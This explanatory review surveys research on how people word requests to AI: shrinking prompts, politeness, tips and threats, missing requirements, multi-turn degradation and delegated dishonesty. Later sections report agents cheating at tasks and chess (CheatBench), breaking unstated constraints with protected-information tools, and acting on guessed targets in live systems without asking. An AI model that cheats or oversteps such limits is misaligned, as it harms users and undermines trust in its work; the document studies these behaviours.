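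Expertise is another plausible explanation. The 16 professionals had long experience with research agents and coding assistants, and may have learned that vague instructions go wrong. Šekrst and Karlić also took a preliminary look at prompts from a Reddit community where people trade prompting advice, and found the opposite trends to those in the shared chats. They suggest that two styles may be emerging, with ordinary users compressing their requests and technical users expanding them. But people who post prompts to a forum may pick their most elaborate ones. The study also had no information about who wrote the shared chats, and assumed they came from ordinary users.

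The way people choose which chats to share could even produce the whole trend. Suppose that in both years half of all task requests leave out the action, and that people share only the chats that go well. Suppose also that in 2023 a request without the action was 60% as likely to succeed as one that named it. Among shared chats, the proportion without the action would then be

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

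If both kinds of request were equally likely to succeed by 2025, the proportion would rise to 50%. The real figures were 37.1% and 52.0%. The example's own numbers are invented, and people share failures too, especially funny ones. But it shows that better models could change the shared chats in almost exactly this way even if no user wrote differently.

ChatGPT also gained many users between 2023 and 2025. The newcomers may have written shorter prompts than the early adopters from the start, which would have shortened the average prompt even if no one's beliefs about the AI had changed.

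### Did beliefs change, or did short prompts start to work?

Even if the same people did begin to write less, their beliefs about ChatGPT may not have changed. Someone in a hurry might type "to English", get a good translation and type it again the next day. She has learned that short prompts work, perhaps without wondering why. Šekrst and Karlić infer users' beliefs from the wording of their prompts, so the same prompts can't be independent evidence that those beliefs caused the wording.

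*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment that shows how readily people adjust to the results they get. In it, 1,893 people tried to recreate a target image by describing it to an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned some to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others to the more capable DALL-E 3, without telling them which they had. Everyone made at least ten attempts, and the best fifth earned a bonus.

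People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average than the other group's, and the gap widened as they went on. Participants didn't know which model they were using, so the two groups had no reason to start with different beliefs about it. They responded to the pictures they got, and may well have formed a belief along the way, such as "this one can handle detail", but the experiment didn't measure this.

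The longer prompts helped, but only with the more capable model, DALL-E 3. Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3 and found that the better model accounted for about half of the DALL-E 3 group's advantage. The other half came from how that group had adapted its prompts. Running those adapted prompts through DALL-E 2 produced no significant benefit.

A better model therefore led to longer prompts in this experiment, whereas ChatGPT users seem to have written less as the model improved. Both can make sense. Jahani and colleagues describe the quality of a result with the equation

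quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ (theta) is the model's capability, s is the user's skill at writing prompts and x is the effort the user puts in. If each unit of effort costs the user k, the best amount of effort is

x* = ln(θs / k) / (θs)

This amount rises with the model's capability only until θs reaches about 2.7 times k, and then it falls, contrary to the paper's statement that it rises with capability. The table shows this for a user with a skill of 1 and an effort penalty of 0.1 per unit.

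| Model's capability (θ) | Best amount of effort (x*) | Resulting quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.90 |

Describing a picture in detail to a very weak model mostly doesn't help. Detail becomes more useful as the model improves, then less necessary once the model is strong enough to give a good result without much of it. DALL-E 3 in 2023 may have been at the stage where improvement made detail more useful, and ChatGPT in 2025 at the stage where it made detail less necessary. The tasks also differ, because copying a particular photograph takes much more description than asking for a paragraph in English.

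### Changing only the reader

To isolate the effect of beliefs, researchers need to change only what people believe about the reader. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes such an experiment by the psychologist Moritz Reis and colleagues. They asked 500 people to write reports of an unusual headache and of flu-like symptoms, and told them that either an AI chatbot or a human doctor would read the reports.

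Reports for the chatbot averaged 228.7 characters, about a tenth shorter than the average of 255.6 for a doctor. The chatbot reports were also less suitable for judging how urgently the patient needed treatment. The same was true among participants who really had the symptoms at the time.

People told an AI less than they told a doctor, although the professionals at Google DeepMind told it more than they told a colleague. One possible reason for the difference is that a patient supplies facts only she knows, while a manager supplies instructions that a good colleague could do without. Wilfried Kunde, who led the Würzburg study, suspects that people told the AI less because of uniqueness neglect, the fear of being treated as an average case. That fear could also have led people to give more detail, but on average they gave less. The researchers also mention doubts about AI's diagnostic ability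 and worries about privacy. Swapping a doctor for a chatbot changes several beliefs at once, and the experiment, as the university describes it, doesn't separate them.

People describing simple shapes have sometimes shown the reverse pattern. In the first of three experiments in *Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction* (Dunn and Cai, 2025), British participants typed descriptions so that a partner could pick out one shape from four. Half the time a single word such as "square" was enough, and the researchers counted how often participants added an unnecessary detail, as in "blue square". The partner was always a script, but some participants believed it was a person and others believed it was a computer. Those who believed it was a computer added unnecessary detail in 39.6% of descriptions, compared with 30.1% for those who believed it was a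 person.

This result is fragile because it depends on leaving out 19 people who didn't believe what the researchers had told them about their partner. With those people included, the difference was no longer significant. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) notes that only one of Dunn and Cai's three experiments found more unnecessary detail for the computer overall. The partner's style mattered far more. In the first experiment, people added unnecessary detail 55.7% of the time if their partner did so and 16.3% if it didn't. An assistant's habits may therefore influence how much its users write, whatever they believe about it.

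People can also write less without leaving out information. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) compared real customers' messages to chatbots with messages to human agents. Customers were terser, less grammatical and less polite with chatbots, but an AI model that rated the messages found no significant difference in how informative or clear they were. The customers weren't randomly assigned to a chatbot or a person, so those with simpler problems may have ended up with the chatbot. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a shorter prompt is less complete.

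A 2006 study by Pearson and colleagues, which Dunn and Cai describe, comes closest to isolating the effect of a belief about a machine. People talked to what they thought was either a basic or an advanced computer. Both gave the same scripted replies, but people copied the computer's word choices more when they thought it was basic. Their belief about its ability was enough to change how they wrote, though the study measured borrowed words, not how much detail people gave.

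None of these experiments changed what people thought the AI was trying to do. To test the effect of those beliefs directly, researchers could give everyone the same assistant, tell some people that it follows instructions to the letter and others that it fills gaps as a sensible person would, and count the requirements in each person's first request.

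## Do people try to please, pay or frighten an AI, and does it work?

People sometimes add words to a request that give the AI no information about the task. They say please, promise a tip, threaten to destroy the AI, say that their career depends on the answer, or praise its intelligence. Taken literally, a tip makes sense only if the AI wants money, and a threat only if it fears being destroyed. But people can use either without believing this, perhaps because someone online said that it worked.

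### How recipes spread

In late 2023 many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4, the model behind it, had grown lazy, giving simplified answers and refusing some tasks. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said it had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended any change.

Users proposed the "winter break hypothesis", that GPT-4 had learned from human writing that people slow down in December. The developer Rob Lynch tested this by telling the model that it was either May or December. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, its answers were 5% shorter when told it was December. Some people couldn't reproduce the result, and Finance Magnates reported that the AI researcher Ian Arawjo considered the theory fundamentally flawed. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that people might write in less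 detail in December, but that the difference was small enough to be chance.

One user got longer answers by promising a tip. Another typed "yes you can" when ChatGPT said it couldn't browse the internet, and Fortune (2024) reported that this seemed to work. Semafor reported that ChatGPT's work also improved when users advised it to take a breath or claimed to have no hands. These tricks suggest quite different ideas of what the AI is like: a worker who wants to be paid, a nervous one who needs encouragement, and a kind one who will do more for somebody who can't type. A longer answer would seem to confirm any of these ideas, but longer answers aren't necessarily better.

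Some prompting recipes spread as ready-made texts. In October 2024 a user called eigenrobot posted his custom instructions for ChatGPT on X, where people bookmarked them about 7,700 times. *Don't Worry About Formalities* (Gunderson, 2025) traces how users recommended this "eigenprompt", adapted it and discussed the results. When someone posted Claude's unusual advice on dancing to electronic music, other users recognised the eigenprompt from the style of the answer alone.

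The eigenprompt instructs the model to be sarcastic and to disagree, instead of showing the usual servility. It also tells the model to be dismissive when a request irritates it, which Gunderson takes as a sign that users assume it has feelings. Another line tells the model to reply "!!!!" if a policy prevents a straight answer, which assumes that the model can tell when a rule is restricting it. Gunderson calls such prompts "algorithmic folklore". They are good evidence of which theories about AI are circulating, but weaker evidence of what each user believes, since people can copy a prompt without holding the theory behind it.

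### How many people say please

Surveys suggest that politeness to AI is common. YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries in the summer of 2025. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* reports that 43% said they regularly say "please" or "thank you", while 17% said they never do. In a poll of 2,000 American office workers who use AI, commissioned by the company TripleTen and reported by Scripps News, 86% said they use these words, but only 27% said they use them every time.

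Courtesy is much rarer in what people type. In the shared ChatGPT conversations that Šekrst and Karlić studied, the share of requests with a politeness marker, such as "please" or "thanks", fell from 16.2% in 2023 to 10.9% in 2025. The 95% confidence interval for that drop is about 2 to 8 percentage points. In the Claude conversations that Shao and colleagues analysed, an AI model rated the user's tone as blunt (terse, unsoftened commands) in 81.5%, polite in 5.6% and rude in 0.9%.

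People may be counting differently. Someone who says "please" once in a conversation of ten messages can call herself polite, even if the other nine contain nothing polite. This explains less of the gap with the Claude figures, which describe whole conversations. The rating model may have ignored a single "please", or people may remember the times they were polite better than the times they weren't. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* describes another survey, in which nearly 70% of users admitted to having sworn at a chatbot.

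### Habit, manners and fear

Most of the reasons people give for being polite to an AI don't require the AI to care about it. A developer quoted in Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* uses "please" because that is how he would talk to a real person. One of the office workers worried that being rude to a robot "might carry over" to people. Another thought that AI was more likely to respond correctly to a request with "please" in it, which someone could believe without thinking the AI wants courtesy.

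A minority of people are polite to AI because they fear what it might do in future. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a survey of more than 1,000 people by the publisher Future, in which 12% said they were polite in case of a robot uprising. Talker Research, which asked a vaguer question, found that 39% of Americans think our past behaviour towards AI will one day be taken into account somehow. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, played on the same idea when someone asked him how much users' politeness costs, replying "Tens of millions of dollars well spent–you never know" (quoted in Arnet (2025), *Should You Thank Your AI?*). But someone who worries about a future AI may still think today's ChatGPT doesn't care about manners.

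Šekrst and Karlić argue that one polite prompt in ten is too many to be incidental, and suggest that a stable minority of users is being cautious about the future. The prompts can't show this, because a "please" typed out of fear looks the same as one typed out of habit.

Experiments have not separated habit from the belief that somebody is there either. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 1,684 people by Lazebnik and colleagues, in which politeness faded faster over a session with an AI than with a human. A human-like avatar slowed the decline. People may start with their usual manners and drop them when nobody seems to notice, and a face on the screen may keep the habit going. Or the face may make them more inclined to believe that somebody is there. In a smaller study by Hu and colleagues, 25 students were more polite to ChatGPT when they spoke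 to it than when they typed, and also thought it more conscious, but speaking aloud could have caused both.

When researchers ask directly, people don't seem to assume that an AI shares human motives. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) had 162 people rate how motivated either a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do various tasks, 60 in all. The two sets of ratings had no detectable correlation (r = −0.13). For instance, people thought humans would be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and an AI would not. Some may have meant that an AI couldn't do it, since the researchers told only those rating humans to assume the human was capable. Still, the result makes it less likely that people who offer a chatbot money sincerely think it wants to be rich.

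### From "be nice" to "be rude"

Some early research supported the idea that emotional wording improves answers. *Theory of Mind and Self-Presentation in Human-LLM Interactions* (Wester, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study in which Li and colleagues reported better output after adding sentences such as "This is very important to my career." In 2024 Yin and colleagues found that impolite prompts often led to worse results, although extreme politeness didn't reliably help.

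*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) later found a difference in the opposite direction. It tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, each written in five tones. The model answered 84.8% correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a difference of two answers.

The advantage of rudeness almost disappeared when the same researchers tested it more thoroughly. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), a larger study, ran the 50 questions ten times in each tone, and GPT-4o scored 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones. It also tested four models on 570 questions from a standard test covering 57 subjects, asking each question ten times in each of seven tones. The new tones were flattery ("you are never wrong") and threats ("I will destroy you"). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven tones.

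| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Threats made three of the four models less accurate, and GPT-5-nano gave about 63 fewer right answers out of 570. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash improved, with seven or eight more right answers. That gain was statistically significant, but the test treated ten runs of the same questions as the sample, so it can show only that the threat helps with those questions. Flattery did not significantly improve any model's accuracy, and it made Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite much less accurate.

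Dobariya and Kumar suggest that hostile wording makes some models think harder and others check for misuse, but they call this speculative. They also cite a 2025 report in which Meincke, Mollick and colleagues found that politeness sometimes improved and sometimes lowered a model's performance.

Other tests disagree about which tone is best. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), GPT, Gemini and Llama models did better with neutral or very polite prompts than with very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons. Each very rude score appears in two comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than 36 separate results. Mehta and colleagues compared 22,500 prompts and responses in three languages and found that politeness improved the quality of responses by up to 11%. But the best style was courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish. Their measure of quality also included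 toxicity and readability, so a response could score higher for being less toxic or easier to read without being more correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that tone has no stable relationship with performance.

### Offering money and stirring up emotions

Nahum and colleagues tested promises and punishments on five models with a more varied set of about 1,300 tasks. Before some tasks they added a sentence such as "Successfully completing this task will earn you a $1000 reward". They asked the models how motivated they were and had an AI judge score the results.

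The models reported more motivation when the researchers offered them money, threatened them with punishment or encouraged them. Given a choice between two tasks, they were also more likely to choose one that came with a reward or a punishment. But their work didn't reliably improve, though some models put in more visible effort or did slightly better with some of these prompts. Presenting money as something to lose worked better than presenting it as something to win for every model except Llama, and it consistently produced longer answers. A user who judges an AI by how much it writes could therefore notice a real effect from mentioning money and wrongly conclude that the answers are better.

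Discouragement had a more consistent effect. When the researchers said that a task was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard, every model's effort and performance fell. Telling a model not to bother is close to an instruction, so a model that simply follows instructions would also try less, even without anything like low morale.

A prompting technique can work even when the belief behind it is false. In human writing, high stakes often go with careful work, so a model trained on that writing may give a fuller answer when a prompt mentions a reward, even if it has no use for the money.

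Emotional appeals seem to do even less. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three main models on six sets of questions, from school mathematics to medicine. It added short expressions of happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise to the start of questions, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On medical questions, "I am extremely afraid" had much the same effect as "I am afraid", and sentences written by people did no better than those written by an AI.

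On the mathematics questions, DeepSeek scored 95.0% with no emotion expressed and between 94.6% and 95.4% when one of the six emotions was expressed before the question. Paraphrasing the question itself lowered its score by 1.5 to 6.6 points. So a user's time is probably better spent on wording a maths problem than on pleading.

### Why the folklore survives

An average close to zero can hide real effects that cancel out. Zhao and colleagues found small gains on some tasks and small losses on others, with the widest spread on questions about social situations. They also trained a small program to pick an emotion for each question, and it did better than using the same emotion throughout, which suggests that some of the variation is systematic. In Dobariya and Kumar's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score varied by only 1.3 points between tones, but the best and worst tones were 18 to 23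 points apart in the most sensitive subjects, such as professional law and formal logic. That gap is only about two questions, though, because each subject had ten.

Suppose a threat raises a model's chance of answering one question correctly from 40% to 70%, and lowers its chance on another from 70% to 40%. Its average across the two questions is 55% with or without the threat. A careful user who tries the first question twenty times each way will probably see a large and real improvement, but she would be wrong to recommend threats for everything. Someone who tests the second question just as carefully may conclude that threats backfire, so people can give contradictory advice based on honest evidence.

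Most people are less careful than this, and they have more reason to try a recipe, such as a threat or a tip, after a bad answer. If a model gets a question right half the time, asking again will fix half of its wrong answers, whether the user adds a threat, a tip or nothing. People who get a better answer after a threat also have more reason to post about it than people who don't.

### Trying to impress an AI

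An AI that screens job applicants can favour some qualities over others whether or not it wants anything, so applicants have a practical reason to guess which ones. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found, across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, that people who thought an AI would assess them emphasised their analytical side and played down their intuition and emotions.

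In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college and were told that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, they described their approach as more analytical for the AI (6.00 against 5.59, d = 0.44) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82, d = −0.43). They also expected the AI to put much more emphasis on analytical qualities than a human would (5.79 against 4.19, d = 1.23).

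The effect was smaller when people had something to gain. In one study, 1,789 people competing for places in a pool of research participants ranked eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive. The ranks of the analytical attributes could total from 10 (all at the top) to 26 (all at the bottom). The median total was 16 among people expecting an AI assessor and 18 among those expecting a human (r = 0.11). Among 278 freelancers applying for a job as an event planner, those expecting an AI also described themselves as slightly more analytical (d = 0.25), although the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment.

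People also exaggerate for human assessors, but less. In another study, participants averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 for a human and 5.85 for an AI. The researchers gave the example of an employer requiring a score above 6, which 27% of participants would meet only if an AI assessed them. A separate study found no sign that knowing more about AI made people shift less.

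Goergen and colleagues then challenged people's beliefs about the algorithm, which the experiments on how much people write for an AI did not do. They asked some participants to consider why they might be wrong about what the algorithm was good at assessing. These participants had a median of 20 for the analytical attributes, where a lower number means they presented themselves as more analytical. People expecting a human assessor also had a median of 20, while those who simply expected an AI had 18. In a second experiment, the researchers told some participants that it was a mistake to think an algorithm couldn't process emotions, and asked them to write down why it might focus on emotions and intuition. These participants presented themselves as less analytical (a median of 21) than people expecting a human (20), while those who simply expected an AI presented themselves as more analytical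 (19).

This is good evidence that a belief about what an AI values can change what people tell it, but the belief may not account for the whole change. In a preliminary test, when people questioned their assumptions, their belief about the AI moved from 5.55 to 5.19, only a little over halfway to their belief about human assessors (4.90). Yet the same exercise brought their self-descriptions to the level seen with human assessors. The second exercise brought the belief to the human level, and self-descriptions went past it. Writing about why an algorithm might value intuition may have made people think of intuition, or hinted at what the researchers wanted to see.

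## What do people leave out of requests, and what fills the gap?

Leaving out a requirement can lower a model's accuracy far more than being polite or rude, which rarely changed it by more than a few points. People often leave requirements out without noticing.

Underspecification means leaving out a requirement that matters, so that several conflicting results would all fit the request. Yang, Shi and colleagues illustrate this with an AI trip advisor in *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025). Its developer has told it to personalise its recommendations, sound friendly, avoid handling bookings and clear up ambiguous preferences. A user then asks for a seven-day trip to China in July. The developer's instructions don't cover whether to warn about the weather or mention visas, so one version of the advisor may do both and another neither. Without those warnings, the user could book a week of outdoor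 activities during rainy weather or not learn about the visa until they reach the border.

Leaving out a detail makes a request underspecified only if the detail matters. Someone who would accept any font doesn't need to mention one. When a missing detail does matter, the person may have taken it for granted, never thought of it, or been unable to put it into words.

Yang and colleagues wrote mainly about developers, whose prompts have to work for many strangers. They consider the problem less serious for people who chat with an assistant, because those people can keep trying until they get one good answer. Being able to try again is less reassuring when the assistant can delete files or spend money.

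### Which requirements models guess

The researchers chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, failures GPT-4o predicted and mistakes smaller models made. They kept only requirements that at least one of three human annotators considered important.

They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's requirements and left out the other ten, rotating the selection so that every requirement appeared equally often. They ran the prompts on GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, and checked the answers against both the stated and unstated requirements. Simple programs checked some requirements, and a language model checked the rest, agreeing with human checkers 95.6% of the time.

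On average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers. Models met 70.7% of unstated format rules this reliably, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply in some situations and not others. Developers can train a model to provide a summary by default because one suits almost any long answer, but a holiday plan needs a weather warning only for some trips.

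Developers don't seem to know which requirements they can safely omit. The models reliably guessed 65.2% of the requirements taken from real developers' prompts, so much of what those developers wrote was unnecessary.

A default can also change without the user hearing about it. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. When a newer version replaced an older one, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between May and August 2024, one update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim, so users who had learned to expect such answers by default would often have been wrong afterward.

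Stating everything was no solution with these models. They met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt stated just one, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when a prompt stated 19, and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. An average of 85% sounds respectable until one asks how often an answer gets everything right. If each miss were independent of the others, the probability would be

0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.05

or about one answer in twenty. Real misses probably cluster, which would make fully correct answers more common than that. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but others failed for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points when it had many other requirements to meet.

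Yang and colleagues had more success with a program that searched for the best set of requirements to state. It improved Llama 3.3's accuracy by 3.8% on average and made the prompts more than 40% shorter, largely by dropping requirements the model met without being told. A person would need to know the model's defaults to do the same by hand.

### What current agents do

Models have since become much better at following instructions, and the tests from 2026 mostly concern agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as writing answers. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three recent models with written rules about when to act and when to check with the user chose correctly at least 97.3% of the time, after adjusting for how common each answer was. This suggests that a clearly stated rule now has a very good chance of working, but the test didn't impose 19 requirements at once,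 so long lists may still cause trouble.

Unstated rules are a different case. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting a folder's permissions, and removed one kind of information at a time or made it vague. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The table compares the results for complete and incomplete requests.

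| What the request lacked | Completed the task (%) | Respected the constraints (%) | Did both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| The goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints on what the agent may do | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Users usually notice when they leave out a goal, because the work doesn't get done. When they leave out a constraint, the agent finishes as often as when the constraint is stated, so they may see nothing wrong. None of the 2,880 runs without stated constraints both completed the task and stayed within the limits.

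The zero partly reflects how Huang and colleagues built the tasks. They gave agents tools that could access protected information, and counted the use of those tools as a violation even if the request no longer prohibited it. A new employee might break some of the same rules if nobody mentioned them. When the request stated the constraints vaguely, agents succeeded 33.7% of the time.

The figures for missing goals are too pessimistic in a different way. Some agents stopped to ask what the user wanted, which was sensible, but nobody answered them. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of an answer by giving each run that contained a question the success rate of the same system on the complete request. Success with a missing goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. Success with missing constraints rose only from zero to 3.2%, because agents hardly ever asked about them. We can work out roughly how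 rarely. Every run in that condition had failed, so all of the estimated success comes from runs with a question:

share of runs with a question ≈ 0.032 / 0.765 ≈ 0.04

This assumes that the agents that asked would have done about as well as average with complete instructions. If so, agents asked in about one run in 25.

Yang and colleagues found that stronger models guessed more of the missing requirements. In Huang's results, however, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates on complete requests but came fourth and fifth out of five when part of the request was vague or missing.

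### Guessing which file you meant

The professionals who briefed an AI at length feared that it would continue when it should have stopped. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this, using 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. They worded each job in 32 ways, varying how clear the intended action, its target and its possible consequences were, and turned off the step in which an agent asks permission for each command.

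Vagueness about the target hurt performance most. When the request named the exact object and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%. Agents typically found something that plausibly fitted the description and acted on it. Vague wording about the action itself had a smaller effect, with the rate falling from 50.9% to 29.4%.

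How much harm a mistake could do made little difference to whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the job affected a small, contained system and in 64.0% when it affected a shared or live one. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily tell what to ask when a request leaves out the target (which branch?), but that danger doesn't indicate any particular missing fact.

How often an agent asked questions depended heavily on the product. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 44.5% of runs in Anthropic's Claude Code, and DeepSeek V4 asked in only 1.7% in a tool called OpenCode. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own software and 10.5% in OpenCode. The professionals' fear fits DeepSeek V4 in OpenCode well and Haiku in Claude Code much less well. Haiku and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and stronger ones may ask at different rates.

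Users can't necessarily learn what an AI will do by asking it. Pochampally gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, short scenarios with a proposed action. In one, a user wants generated files cleared out of a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the bin is reasonable, because the user can restore it for 30 days, but permanently deleting it is riskier. The models either judged whether to go ahead or carried out the task with simulated tools. All ten chose to ask the user less often when carrying out the task than when judging the action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

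This may help explain why Ji's agents ignored danger. When Pochampally's models only judged actions, they were 17 to 63 percentage points less likely to approve irreversible ones. Some scenarios also differed in other ways, so the exact effect of irreversibility is uncertain. But a model can recognise a risk when a question draws attention to it and still overlook it in the middle of a task.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

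People can also fill gaps later by starting with a short request and adding details as they go. This is part of a chatbot's appeal, but Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that adding details this way makes models much less reliable.

Researchers took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems, and split each into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to calculate how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then mentions, over the next few messages, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and, perhaps last, the melting. If the model answers before the user mentions the melting, its answer will be three hours. The correct answer is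 five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

All 15 models did worse when instructions came in pieces, and their scores fell by 39% on average. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording doesn't explain the drop. The models mostly became less consistent rather than less able to do the tasks. Their scores in the best tenth of conversations fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad conversations about the same task more than doubled.

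Laban and colleagues traced much of the problem to models answering too soon. A model fills the gaps with assumptions, produces a full solution and then relies on it too heavily when new details arrive. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, even splitting an instruction into two messages hurt performance. Repeating all the details in a final message recovered about half the loss for GPT-4o, which scored 93.0% with the complete instruction, 59.1% with pieces and 76.6% with pieces followed by a recap.

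Later models have improved somewhat. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a retest by Laban's team in which the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Laban suspects that models do worse in real conversations, because his simulated users never changed their minds. On the other hand, few people present a maths problem one fact at a time.

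Training may be able to remove much of what remains. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the models have the ability they need but misread what the user means. Liu, Zhu and colleagues, who wrote it, reduced the loss by having a separate program rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw accuracy fall by as much as 65%. They trained a model to keep a short running summary, and it did better even when they later gave it the whole conversation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports largely closing the gap in five models by training each on its own behavior when it received everything at once.

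For now, someone whose conversation has gone wrong will often do better to collect the details and start a new chat. Few people are likely to discover this for themselves, because after six messages and a bad answer they will naturally assume the AI can't do the task, when it might have managed with all the details in one message.

### What a correct guess teaches

When an AI system correctly guesses a detail that a user left out of a request, she learns to leave it out next time. Similarly, ChatGPT users may have learned from good translations that "to English" was enough. If the detail is that she wants a summary at the top of a report, she can usually leave it out and save some typing.

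The same lesson is dangerous for requirements that seldom apply. Suppose a woman uses an assistant to plan her trips, and that one trip in twenty needs a visa. Suppose also that the assistant fails to mention the visa half the time. The probability that she gets through 20 trips without a single missing warning is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.5)²⁰ ≈ 0.60

So after 20 trips, three in five such users would have seen no failures. They could reasonably conclude that the assistant takes care of visas, but the next time they needed one, there would still be a 50% chance that the assistant wouldn't mention it.

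Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that people notice when a warning is missing. They can see a wrong date or a clumsy sentence, but they may not realize a warning was missing until something goes wrong. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about developers who write a prompt, look at a few answers and fix what they see. This trial and error rarely uncovers requirements that are conditional, seldom violated by models or hard to check, such as whether the suggested sights are close together. People therefore learn most from experience about the defaults they use every day, and little about the rare cases in which an omission could hurt them.

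### Leaving it vague on purpose

People seldom state honesty as a requirement. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of how often AI agents cheat at tasks, found that adding "Don't cheat!" or telling agents to submit their own work could greatly reduce cheating but didn't reliably prevent it. Agents also cheated much less at chess when the researchers asked them to show their ability against other players instead of telling them to beat the best chess programs.

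A person might also leave honesty out of a request because she would profit from dishonesty. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which people see ten rolls of a die and report the results. They earn one cent for each point they report. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report would earn 35 cents, while a report of ten sixes would earn 60.

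In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. In the second experiment, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. The results were very similar. The table gives approximate figures for both experiments, counting only those who delegated in the second.

| How people reported | What they had to do | Honest (%) |
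|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Report each roll | 95 |
| Through rules | Say which number the program should report for each roll | 75 |
| Through examples | Pick an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest dataset to train it on | 50 |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15 |

Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" knows she is asking for a lie, but if she turns a dial towards profit instead, she can get false reports without explicitly asking for them.

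The dial makes cheating look more common than the other methods do, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. People who chose at random would have been honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. But random choices can't explain the whole result, because they would also have put only 14% of people at maximum profit, and at least a quarter chose it, judging by figures in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls and when they relabelled the dial. Some people who chose a middle setting may still have been unsure what it would do.

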